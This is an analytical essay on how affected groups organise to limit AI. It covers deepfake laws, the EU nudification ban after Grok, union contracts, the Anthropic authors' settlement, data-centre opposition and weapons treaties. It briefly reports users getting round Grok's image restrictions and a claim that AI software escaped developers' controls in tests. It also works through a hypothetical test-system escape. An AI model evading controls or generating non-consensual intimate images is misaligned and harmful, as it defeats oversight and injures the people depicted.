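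An organisation formed for another purpose has already done the work of bringing people together. This helps explain why a trade union could contact residents about SyRI, the Dutch fraud-detection system. Olson argued that large organisations survive by offering members something that outsiders can't get, such as insurance, or by making membership compulsory.

A funder can pay for a campaign even if her own share of the gain is tiny. Many charities work this way, which is one reason proxies are so common. Commercial funders also pay for lawsuits, but they expect a share of the proceeds, as they did in the British sub-postmasters' case.

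Lawyers who work for a percentage of the award solve Olson's problem when the claim is for money. If 10 million people have each lost a dollar, a lawyer who will receive a quarter of the award has $2.5 million at stake, so she has enough reason to sue even though none of her clients does. A prohibition produces no award for her to share, so unless a statute makes the losing side pay her fees, she has much more reason to seek money than a rule.

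People may also act because they identify with the group. Olson thought this too rare to matter much in economic affairs, but admitted that his theory was not much use for studying religious and philanthropic groups. A woman who campaigns against sexual deepfakes because they target women does so without weighing her share of the benefit against her travel costs.

### The Take It Down Act

Unlike the customer who lost a dollar, someone depicted in a sexual deepfake may suffer badly no matter how many other victims there are. But most victims don't know each other, and many would rather not discuss the images in public. A new law would also mainly protect people who haven't been depicted yet, so an existing victim would get only a small share of the benefit.

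In October 2023, Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Aledo, Texas, learned that a classmate had used AI to make fake nude pictures of her and her friends and shared them on Snapchat. The same month, girls at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, including 14-year-old Francesca Mani, found out that boys there had made similar pictures. The victims in each case went to school together, which made it much easier for them and their parents to share what they knew.

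The teenagers supplied the case for a law, but they needed policy entrepreneurs to get it passed. Berry's mother spent months trying to get the pictures removed, and Snapchat took them down only after the office of Ted Cruz, a senator from Texas, intervened. Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024, and Berry and Mani campaigned for it with their families. Melania Trump took up the bill in 2025, and the House of Representatives passed it by 409 votes to 2. When enforcement began, the FTC's chairman thanked her for her dedication (FTC, 2026).

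The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images without consent, whether the images are authentic or synthetic (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026). Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request. This duty covers real pictures as well as "digital forgeries" (FTC, *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now*, 2026). The maximum civil fine is $53,088 per violation (National Law Review, *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026).

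Neither part is aimed at the company that makes an undressing app. The platform duty mainly applies to services that the FTC describes as primarily providing a forum for material from users. An app that sends a picture back to one customer hardly fits that description. The victim must also find the picture before she can ask anyone to remove it.

These limits on the law's scope may help explain why it passed easily. Large platforms already removed much material on request, and Meta supported the bill. Some of the strongest criticism came from the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an organisation founded by a victim of such images. It welcomed the criminal ban but opposed the removal duty, because it thought people could misuse the duty to suppress lawful material and doubted that the duty would help victims.

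### Grok and the European ban

In late December 2025, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, gained a picture-editing feature on his social network X. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) recounts how users soon filled X with sexualised images of women and girls. Grok produced millions of them, according to Biometric Update's *EU to vote on banning sexualized deepfakes after X’s Grok backlash*. X promised on 14 January to stop this, but the non-profit AI Forensics found that users could still get round the restrictions six days later.

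Attribution was unusually easy because the images appeared in public and Musk controlled both the tool and the platform. xAI at first declined to add safeguards and said it would hold users responsible instead, according to an article reposted on SoylentNews.

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the EU's AI Act contained no ban on such tools, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) points out. In February 2026 a coalition of children's rights, mental health and families' organisations demanded one in a joint letter, according to 5Rights Foundation's *5Rights’ Coalition help secure EU ban on nudifying AI but gaps remain*. 5Rights led the coalition, so it has an interest in stressing its own part.

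Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament (MEP), initiated the ban, according to Politico reporting relayed in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. A group of 57 MEPs backed it (The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026)). Governments at first disagreed in their comments to the Council of the EU. Ireland supported adding a ban, while Finland objected that new prohibitions would delay the other amendments. France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia then threatened to block the whole package, and the governments added a ban to their position at the last minute (Bertuzzi's *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries’ position* (2026)).

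Proxies and politicians were the most visible campaigners, but some politicians belonged to the affected group. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 MEPs. They found that the sites depicted 46 women, about one in six female MEPs, and four men in deepfake pornography or associated them with it. The category is broad. Only eight MEPs, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online, while 22 had pages that put a link to an undressing app beside their biography or portrait. Many of the other results were leftover search records.

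The audit came out after the ban had passed, so it can't have persuaded anyone to vote for it. But the exposure it measured probably made the subject less abstract to legislators. These women could vote on the law themselves, while most harmed groups have to find a politician who will listen.

The ban also passed in a package that gave companies a delay they wanted to the rules on high-risk systems such as hiring software (Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026)). In Wilson's terms, the delay was client politics, since it benefited a fairly small number of companies at the expense of jobseekers and benefit claimants who mostly don't know that software is assessing them. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, calls the new prohibitions rushed and argues that the package as a whole weakened the AI Act (*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026)). Without the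 package, however, supporters of the ban would have needed another law to amend, which might have taken years.

### What the European ban covers

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has banned the maker of an AI system from putting it on the market if its purpose is to generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a general system like Grok if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company has not taken reasonable measures to prevent them. A separate prohibition on child sexual abuse material works in the same way.

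This is still a deployment limit. The regulation's preamble states that the ban should not prevent companies from developing the technical ability to make such images. The ban could affect training indirectly, because the preamble lists cleaning the training data and training a model to refuse requests among the possible safeguards, but a company can instead choose filters added afterwards. *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) reports that Sadia Berdaï, who works for Luxembourg's data protection authority, calls the measure "not a strict prohibition" for roughly this reason.

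The ban on using such tools applies only to "deployers", which the AI Act defines to exclude people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A schoolboy who makes a nude image from a classmate's photograph at home therefore seems to fall outside the ban. If he shares the image, he has to be dealt with under other law. A directive that takes effect in 2027 will require every member state to criminalise making such images and then making them accessible to the public, as Seck and Maier explain.

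Some of the images that caused the outrage may fall outside the ban too. For example, Grok users made fake pictures of Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini. The regulation covers only images of sexual activity or exposed intimate parts, and its preamble excludes partly nude pictures that don't reveal those parts.

National regulators and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Individuals and organisations can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). This gives victims some power over enforcement. But UA.News reports that on the ban's first day, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, and Austria, Belgium and Croatia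 had not appointed regulators. One day is too short to judge the ban, but it will be much harder to enforce against small websites based abroad than against X.

### Writers and performers

Hollywood's writers and actors had strong unions long before generative AI. Studios that sign a union contract generally have to hire on union terms, and a member who works during a strike risks discipline, so workers can't easily enjoy the benefits while leaving the sacrifice to others. These rules are close to the compulsion that Olson thought large unions needed.

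About 11,500 members of the Writers Guild of America began a 148-day strike in May 2023. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, joined them in July and struck for 118 days. Both unions had other demands, especially over streaming pay, but AI became one of the main issues.

Under the writers' contract, nothing a machine generates counts as literary material, so a studio can't hand a writer a chatbot's draft and pay her the lower rate for a rewrite. The studio also can't require her to use AI, and it has to tell her if material it gives her came from AI. The actors' contract requires a studio to get a performer's consent, and usually to pay her, before it makes or uses a digital replica of her. A studio that wants to use a wholly synthetic performer has to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

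The unions can enforce these limits through arbitration, which makes the terms binding. They bind studios as users of AI, but not the companies that build the models, because those companies did not sign the contracts. Neither contract stopped anyone from training a model on scripts or performances, although the writers reserved the right to argue that such training was unlawful.

Collective agreements also expire. The writers' contract ran until 1 May 2026 and the actors' until 30 June, so the unions had to return to bargaining within three years to keep or extend what they had won. The Take It Down Act, by contrast, stays in force unless Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down. The film contracts did not protect everyone in the same union either. SAG-AFTRA's video game performers had to strike separately over AI, for more than ten months in 2024 and 2025.

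Book authors had no similar bargaining power. Most are independent contractors, and American competition law generally prevents contractors from bargaining together over their terms. In August 2024 three writers, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, brought a class action against Anthropic, which had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books.

Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion for about 482,000 works, or roughly $3,100 each before legal fees. No author would spend millions of dollars on a lawsuit to recover that amount, but even a tenth of the fund would give the lawyers $150 million, enough to justify a large risk. The pirate libraries' catalogues also gave the lawyers a good list of the affected books, and no comparable list exists for rejected jobseekers.

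The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* involved a large payment but placed few limits on the company. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to withdraw or retrain any model. The settlement covered only past conduct and gave Anthropic no licence for future training, though it might not need one. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup had ruled that training on the books was fair use, a lawful exception to copyright, and that Anthropic could also buy printed books and scan them. After that ruling, only its library of pirated copies remained a serious liability.

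Alsup's ruling does not bind other judges, and some may disagree with him about training. The cost of the settlement may make other companies more careful about where they get their data, since buying a novel costs far less than $3,100. But authors gained no power to keep their books out of future models.

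## Communities near data centres and limits on computing power

People who live near a data centre already know their neighbours, can often see or hear what bothers them, and usually know who owns the data centre. In Olson's terms, they are a small group with a lot to lose, unlike the authors who sued Anthropic, who were scattered and each had a few thousand dollars at stake. Residents may also suffer before a model trained there has any users, which makes theirs the clearest case of concentrated, visible harm from AI development.

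People on the nearest streets get a data centre's noise and exhaust fumes, but a utility can spread the cost of new power lines and generators over all its customers. In 2025 the independent monitor of PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 eastern states, calculated that existing and expected data centres had added about $9.3 billion to the cost of reserving a year's generating capacity. That is roughly $140 for each of the 67 million people PJM serves, although businesses pay some of it. The few households near a data centre therefore have a strong reason to organise, and many more people have a weaker reason to vote with them.

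The monitor could work from auction prices, but a town normally has to decide about a data centre before it is built, so residents' fears about noise and water are forecasts. Developers may not know much more. In autumn 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, asked developers about their plans, and those behind 70% of medium-sized projects could not answer the questions on community impact, according to ABC13's *TCEQ resumes data center permits before ordered review is completed*.

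### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

In June 2024 the Memphis chamber of commerce unexpectedly announced that xAI would build a supercomputer in the city. The company chose an industrial park in south Memphis, near factories, a gas-fired power station and predominantly Black neighbourhoods. The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company* explains that xAI ran its own gas turbines there without first applying for an air permit, relying on an exemption that lasted 364 days. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit law firm, said there were as many as 35 turbines.

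The law firm also said that nearby residents already faced cancer risks four times the national average. This matters because Hansson's rule requires a system of risks to be equitable, and these residents were already bearing more than their share, though xAI had only just arrived and can't have caused the existing risk.

Evidence about xAI's effect on the air is mixed. The city tested for ten pollutants on two days in June 2025 and found none at dangerous levels, but it did not test for ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Researchers at the University of Tennessee told *Time* that satellite readings of peak nitrogen dioxide around the site were 79% higher than before xAI arrived. Peak levels can rise much more than average levels, and neither result shows whether anyone became ill.

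That same June the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice that it intended to sue. xAI later removed 20 turbines and obtained permits that let it run the other 15 legally, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

Colossus 2, xAI's next data centre, is also in Memphis, but its turbines are about a mile away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and so fall under a different regulator. In July 2025 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told xAI that the turbines needed no air permits because they sat on trailers and were "temporary" and "mobile".

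xAI had at least 27 turbines in Southaven by April 2026, when the NAACP sued under the Clean Air Act. The complaint estimates that they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde a year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. These are the plaintiffs' estimates of what the plant could emit, and nobody has measured them at the turbines. The NAACP later put nitrogen oxides at more than 5,000 tons, presumably because xAI had kept adding turbines. By October there were 69.

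The NAACP wants the court to stop xAI from running the turbines unless they go through Mississippi's permitting process, Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reports. The NAACP also seeks fines of up to about €107,000 a day for each violation, according to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti*. Like Robodebt's victims, the residents are trying to enforce a limit that already exists.

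In June 2026 the US Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. It argued that only the federal government could decide whether such suits continued, and that the data centre mattered to national security because the military uses a version of Grok. On 19 October Judge Debra Brown let the department join but refused to dismiss the case. She wrote that Congress meant individuals to be able to sue even when governments decline to enforce the Act. She also held that the national security concerns were irrelevant, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*.

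On 30 October the judge rejected xAI's own arguments, including its claim that turbines on trailers are mobile sources of pollution. She has not yet decided whether xAI is liable or whether the turbines must stop while the case continues. On 30 November the federal government asked for permission to appeal (Setty (2026), in *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*).

The turbines are still running, and Mississippi's regulator has allowed some of them to operate for five months beyond the original 12 months. The regulator says the ruling does not bind it because it isn't a party to the case, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. The regulator did find that xAI had started building on about 30 acres without the permits that protect local water from construction runoff. The company told investors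 that the fines could reach $6.1 million, about 0.03% of the $20 billion it plans to spend on the data centre.

A win for the NAACP would probably not close Colossus 2. In March 2026 Mississippi permitted a permanent plant with 41 turbines, and xAI says it will remove the temporary ones by July 2027. An order to stop using the temporary turbines before then could leave the company short of electricity, and so limit its computing power, for some months. The residents would still live near a large gas plant.

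### Local bans and ballot measures

A data centre is easier to block before it is built. Developers often need a council to rezone land, and the council can refuse. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up a project in Caledonia, Wisconsin, soon after residents learned that the company was behind a rezoning request (Blackridge Research's *How Data Center Moratoriums Are Reshaping Global Site Selection*).

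A moratorium covers every project in an area for a limited time. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the chip and data centre industries, had counted more than 300 local moratoriums by September 2026. The firm defines a moratorium as a "temporary legal pause", which almost always means that officials stop accepting new applications. Its total also includes a few permanent bans.

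Other counts include weaker rules. *Over half of Indiana counties now restrict data centers* (Indiana Public Media, 2026) uses an Indiana University tracker that lists restrictions in at least 50 places. These are 32 moratoria, four bans and 14 ordinances that regulate data centres without necessarily keeping them out.

Many of the pauses are short. DeKalb County's expired after six months, and Oakland's was for 45 days. In Memphis, an 18-month moratorium failed in a 6–6 city council vote, and the council then adopted a 135-day pause by 7 votes to 5, as Newsweek's *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* reports.

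Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres on 3 November 2026 and favoured limits in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters declined to require public hearings on large industrial projects. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* lists 45 measures because it uses a tracker from Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which also counts advisory questions and votes on agreements with developers.

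The measures vary in strength. Voters in Trenton, Ohio, banned data centres above 25 megawatts, with 80% in favour, whereas those in Port Washington, Wisconsin, had voted in April only to require voter approval for large tax-funded development districts. In Ohio, projects that already have permits will largely go ahead, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

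Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives. The votes therefore mostly took place where opponents had already organised, so the results don't show that nearly every American town opposes data centres. But the margins were large enough that politicians elsewhere will probably notice.

Some campaigns for a public vote have not reached the ballot. In Independence, Missouri, opponents petitioned for a referendum on an ordinance granting tax incentives for a data centre, but a judge ruled in March 2026 that the ordinance was not subject to a referendum (Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*). An Ohio campaign for a statewide ban on data centres above 25 megawatts also failed to qualify for the 2026 ballot, but its organisers are still collecting signatures.

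### Statewide pauses and electricity rules

New York's July 2026 "statewide moratorium" on large data centres stops only one state agency from granting certain environmental permits. Projects can proceed if they need only local permits or if their state applications were complete by 14 July. Governor Hochul estimates that the halt will last a year, but her order sets no deadline and runs until the state finishes an environmental study, according to the National Law Review's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*. Legislators had passed a bill with a threshold of 20 megawatts, compared with 50 in her order, but she had not signed it. Maine's legislature also passed a temporary ban on large data centres, but the governor vetoed it because it affected one particular project, according to Tom's Hardware.

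In August 2026 Texas Governor Greg Abbott paused approvals for data centres to connect to the grid and ordered an audit of the projects. On 21 September he told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits until ERCOT, the grid operator, had completed its review (La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*). Two campaign groups said that within days the regulator had sent preliminary approvals to three gas-fired power projects for data centres, but Abbott's office denied that any permits had been approved.

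Abbott lost re-election on 3 November. The regulator resumed normal permit reviews on 16 November, more than three weeks before ERCOT's report was due. The first permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). Abbott's successor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office in January and has promised her own moratorium. The Texas pause was binding while it lasted, but governors can usually lift limits they have the power to impose alone.

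Electricity tariffs are less dramatic and may last longer. According to the AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*, the utility AEP Ohio refused new data centre connections until July 2025. State regulators then let it charge large new data centres for at least 85% of the power they had requested, even if they used less. Requests fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Much of the drop probably came from speculative requests, since serious developers have less reason to fear paying for power they will use.

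A tariff can also leave other customers paying part of the cost. Indiana regulators approved a $737 million plan to supply a Google data centre, and the companies say Google will pay all of it. Critics expect other customers to pay for $74 million in transmission upgrades.

In December 2025 Louisiana's utility regulator changed its rules to let companies skip a procedure meant to keep costs low for customers. Three residents' groups sued in November 2026, arguing that the regulator had not told the public what it was changing. They have asked a judge to block a 16 December vote on seven more gas plants for a Meta data centre, according to WWNO's *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote* (2026).

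### Residents and unions who want data centres

A data centre can help a town with a shrinking tax base pay for schools and roads without bringing many new residents who need them. Oracle representatives have said a campus in Abilene, Texas, will bring the city about $30 million a year even after a tax reduction. Abilene's sales tax revenue was 34% ahead of the previous year through May 2026, according to Kern. xAI says it is paying millions in taxes in Memphis and has offered $80 million for a water recycling plant.

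The argument that the campus brings permanent jobs is weaker. Oracle representatives promised 1,000 long-term jobs in Abilene, but the Texas Tribune reported that the campus needs about 100 people to run it. Rents in the city have risen by nearly 50%, so a tenant who doesn't work at the campus may be worse off.

Construction work is more substantial, and building unions have supported many projects because a large campus can employ electricians and pipefitters for years. Their members travel between sites, so a union may lose little work if a project moves to the next county, but it would lose much more under a statewide ban.

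Residents and workers who support a data centre have the same kind of claim to take part as those who oppose it. But tax revenue benefits the whole city, while the turbines affect the nearest streets. A citywide majority in favour may therefore be mostly people who will never hear the data centre. Under a fair bargain, the city would spend some of the revenue on protecting those streets, for example by paying for quieter equipment.

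### Whether refusals reduce computing power or move it

Caps of 25 megawatts seem well suited to limiting AI development at the largest training sites. An advanced AI chip needs roughly two kilowatts, including cooling, so a site at the cap could run about 12,500 chips. xAI plans about 860,000 chips for Colossus 2, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

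A company refused by one town can build in another. Suppose it needs two sites and ten towns are suitable. It can still build both if six towns refuse, perhaps at a higher cost, but only one if nine refuse. Local refusals might therefore have almost no effect on how much is built overall until few suitable towns are left, and then a large effect.

Developers can sometimes avoid a city's limit by building just outside the city. SpaceX plans a data centre on land that Brownsville, Texas, removed from its city limits, where the city's moratorium doesn't apply. After Tucson, Arizona, refused to annex the site of a project in August 2025, the developer kept the site under county rules and switched to a cooling system that uses much less water. Tucson's refusal seems to have protected its water without preventing the data centre.

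SemiAnalysis compared the restrictions in force with records of thousands of projects. It found about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity in areas with moratoria, but expected delays to only 2.3 gigawatts, in three projects. That is about 6% of the 38 gigawatts the firm forecasts will open across the country in 2027. Michigan's 45 moratoria had almost no effect. Most moratoria did not cover the relevant site, began after permits were granted, or ended too soon to matter. In other cases, developers were already waiting for equipment such as turbines, so a pause on permits did not delay them further.

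*$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that protesters "blocked or delayed" in the first three months of 2026. "Blocked or delayed" covers both a cancelled campus and one that opens a few months late. SemiAnalysis has criticised another company's count of delays for relying on large announced projects, many of which inexperienced developers might never have built. Data Center Watch's figures could have the same problem.

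SemiAnalysis's estimate is better evidence about 2027, but it leaves out the Texas permit pause and is less informative about later years. Builders had already started work on 22 of the 38 gigawatts, and a freeze on new applications could not affect those. If the freezes reduce capacity, most of the effect should appear from 2028 onwards.

Several kinds of data would help to distinguish a move from a reduction:

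| Evidence | If capacity mostly moves | If limits reduce or delay it |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to each refused project | The company soon opens a similar site elsewhere | The company builds a smaller site, builds years later or gives up |
| Total capacity opened from 2028 | Close to forecasts made before the limits | Below those forecasts, even though chips and power equipment are available |
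| Rents at data centres that already have permits | Rise mainly where new building is restricted | Rise across the country, by more than demand explains |
| The largest training runs | Keep to companies' earlier plans | Start later or use fewer chips |

According to the National Law Review's account of the ballot measures, early market commentary suggests that data centres with permits and power are already becoming more valuable. The limits may be starting to make capacity scarce, though strong demand would also raise the value of these sites. A ban on new sites can also enrich the owners of existing ones, including owners of sites that neighbours already dislike.

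Even a proven shortage of computing power wouldn't show that AI development had slowed. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* points out that slower construction does not stop demand for computing power, and a company short of chips has to choose which demand to meet. It could keep training its next model at full speed and ration access to its existing chatbot. Outsiders would need to know how companies divide their chips between training new models and running existing ones, which they rarely publish.

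## Harm that has not happened yet

Residents can object to a data centre before anyone builds it because they know where it will stand and roughly what it will do to them. People who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI, such as an engineered pandemic or a system that nobody can switch off, have no particular site to object to. They also can't rely on survivors to organise afterwards, as the hibakusha did after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in the hope of preventing another attack. After a large enough catastrophe there might be no later one to prevent, so a survivors' movement would come too late.

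People who want limits before harm occurs therefore need other grounds. They can cite their exposure to the risk, since Hansson's right against imposed risk applies before anyone is hurt. But everyone is exposed, so nobody has a special claim to speak, and opponents can deny that the risk is real. Advocates can also compare the danger with a harm people already know, or argue that smaller incidents are early signs of it.

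How much a smaller incident shows about the risk of a larger one depends on how likely the smaller one would have been anyway. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 10% chance that companies will lose control of a dangerous system. She also thinks a test system is three times as likely to escape if they are heading for that outcome as if they aren't. News of such an escape should raise her estimate to 25%. A colleague who thinks the escape was equally likely either way, because all new software has early faults, should not change his estimate. Reasonable people can read the same incident report and disagree about these relative likelihoods.

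Weapons are a good test of these arguments, because governments have at least once banned one before armies used it.

### The ban on blinding lasers

In October 1995, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to ban the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently. A Red Cross statement reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998) describes this as the first time since 1868 that states had outlawed a weapon before it was deployed on the battlefield. The campaign for the ban therefore could not call on victims of the weapon.

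In 1986, Sweden and Switzerland proposed declaring blinding laser weapons illegal, but most governments thought they were science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996). Louise Doswald-Beck was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, which held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 to establish what the weapons would do. One meeting compared blindness with other battlefield injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed.

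The Red Cross then argued from analogy. The cover of its 1994 brochure showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. The World Blind Union and the Blinded Veterans Association joined the call for a ban. No laser weapon had injured their members, so they stood in for future victims. They were unusually well suited to this because they could say from experience what sudden blindness does to a person, which was the point in dispute.

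In spring 1995 a Chinese company advertised a portable laser at an arms fair, and the leaflet listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes as one of the laser's uses. An American rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away was about to go into production. Doswald-Beck thinks these products helped the campaign, because officials could no longer treat the danger as remote.

The United States had been the only country to oppose a protocol outright at a preparatory meeting that January. In May, Human Rights Watch published a report on American laser programmes, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary in support of a ban. The secretary announced on 1 September that the United States would support negotiations. The conference opened three weeks later, and its chairman settled the text in only four half-day sessions.

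States gave up very little by agreeing to the ban, which covers only lasers designed to blind the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary glasses. It doesn't cover the lasers that armies use to measure distance or guide weapons, even if these sometimes blind someone by accident. Michael Matheson, a former head of the US delegation, told a 2022 webinar held by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) that the narrow scope helped win over reluctant states.

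Ten states also wanted to forbid production. Four objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate, and the protocol left production out. Even this preventive ban therefore limits only deployment. It bars members from using or transferring the weapon, but not from developing or building it.

Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic later published a report that presented the laser ban as a model for banning autonomous weapons. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, replied that the report had overlooked crucial differences. At least two of these seem important. A blinding laser is a particular device, whereas autonomy can be built into any weapon, including missiles and bombs, as Laurent Gisel of the Red Cross told AFP in an interview published by Arab 48. Armies also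 want autonomy far more than they wanted blinding lasers, partly because a drone that doesn't need an operator can keep flying when the enemy jams its radio signal.

A preventive ban on dangerous AI models would face a harder version of both problems. The same training may enable a model to help a chemist design a medicine and to help someone else make a poison, so negotiators could not easily ban one product without also banning useful ones.

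### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". By September 2026, more than 70 states had accepted the resulting text as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

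The convention's 128 members then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 for a review conference, held every five years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. By midweek, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, had counted 98 countries in favour of such rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). *Portugal e mais 97 países apoiam tratado que limite armas autónomas* (dnoticias.pt, 2026) reports that the coalition's list included France, Italy and China.

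China is on the list, but it may support only a limited ban. In 2018 its diplomats said they wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development. If that is still China's position, any treaty it could accept would allow development, as the laser ban does.

The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. Washington suggested spending five years on voluntary guidelines instead, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). Russia, Poland and Japan wanted discussions to continue as before. Diplomats said Russia's procedural objections had forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, and the final talks ran past four in the morning, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

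The convention works by consensus, so any one of these states could have blocked a result. They agreed on a two-year mandate for the expert group to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to A News. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

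The new mandate is a small advance on the 2023 one. The experts can now write the instrument itself, not just possible elements of it. But states have again declined to say whether it will be binding, and any of them can still refuse in 2028. The laser ban became possible when its main opponent changed its position before the conference. In 2026 the opponents largely kept their positions.

Supporters could take the talks outside the convention, as landmine campaigners did. In October, 163 states, more than belong to the convention, backed a UN General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations. A treaty written that way could be stricter, but it would probably begin without the United States, Russia or Israel.

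Gisel also argued for acting in advance by describing anti-personnel mines as an old kind of autonomous weapon, which states banned because a mine can't tell a soldier from a child. He added that AI software had escaped its developers' controls in tests, and asked listeners to imagine such a system inside a weapon. The Red Cross wants to ban weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict and those designed to target people. Gisel doesn't conclude that every automated weapon should be banned, since ships have used automatic defences against missiles for decades with little danger to civilians at sea.

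### People already harmed by AI in war

By November 2026, some of the harm had already happened. Israel used an AI system called Lavender in Gaza to pick out people whose phone use resembled that of Hamas members, and the military could then kill them. Another system tracked suspects to their homes, so their families often died too. In *AI weapons systems are already here*, Kenneth Roth quotes an officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

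But an officer approved each target, so Lavender falls outside a treaty on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Roth argues that, in practice, AI has already taken over the decision. He also reports that American and Russian lawyers weakened a provision in the experts' September text requiring humans to review AI-generated targets before a strike. According to Roth, they also limited the text to war, so it doesn't cover a government's use of such weapons on its own people.

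In Ukraine, civilians have described drones hunting them on their way to shops or schools, but human operators flew those drones remotely. Some newer Russian drones can strike without an operator making the final decision. Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* reports that one of them hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 and killed three civilians. The victims' relatives would be among the clearest members of a harmed group for this treaty if they could establish that the drone was of this newer kind.

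Press accounts of the conference quote diplomats, UN officials, Red Cross staff and campaigners, but no survivors of such attacks. Survivors may have attended, but any part they had was marginal. L'Antidiplomatico's *AI, armi e sorveglianza*, which relays reporting by Middle East Eye, says that delegates barely mentioned Palestine. The Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh had held its own meeting in Brussels the week before, attended by politicians and journalists, but the negotiators were in another country. Its director, Nadim Nashif, told the meeting that companies test their technology on Palestinians and then sell it as proven in battle.

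The leading campaign groups asked governments to let civil society take part. According to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), they argued that independent expertise is valuable. That is a good reason to admit lawyers and engineers, but it doesn't especially favour people who have been injured. At the nuclear talks in 2017, by contrast, a Hiroshima survivor spoke on the first day.

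Many harmed people had a government at the talks with the power to block a decision, because Ukraine and the State of Palestine both belong to the convention. But Ukraine's government has divided interests, since its civilians are under drone attack and its soldiers are experimenting with autonomous weapons to defend them.

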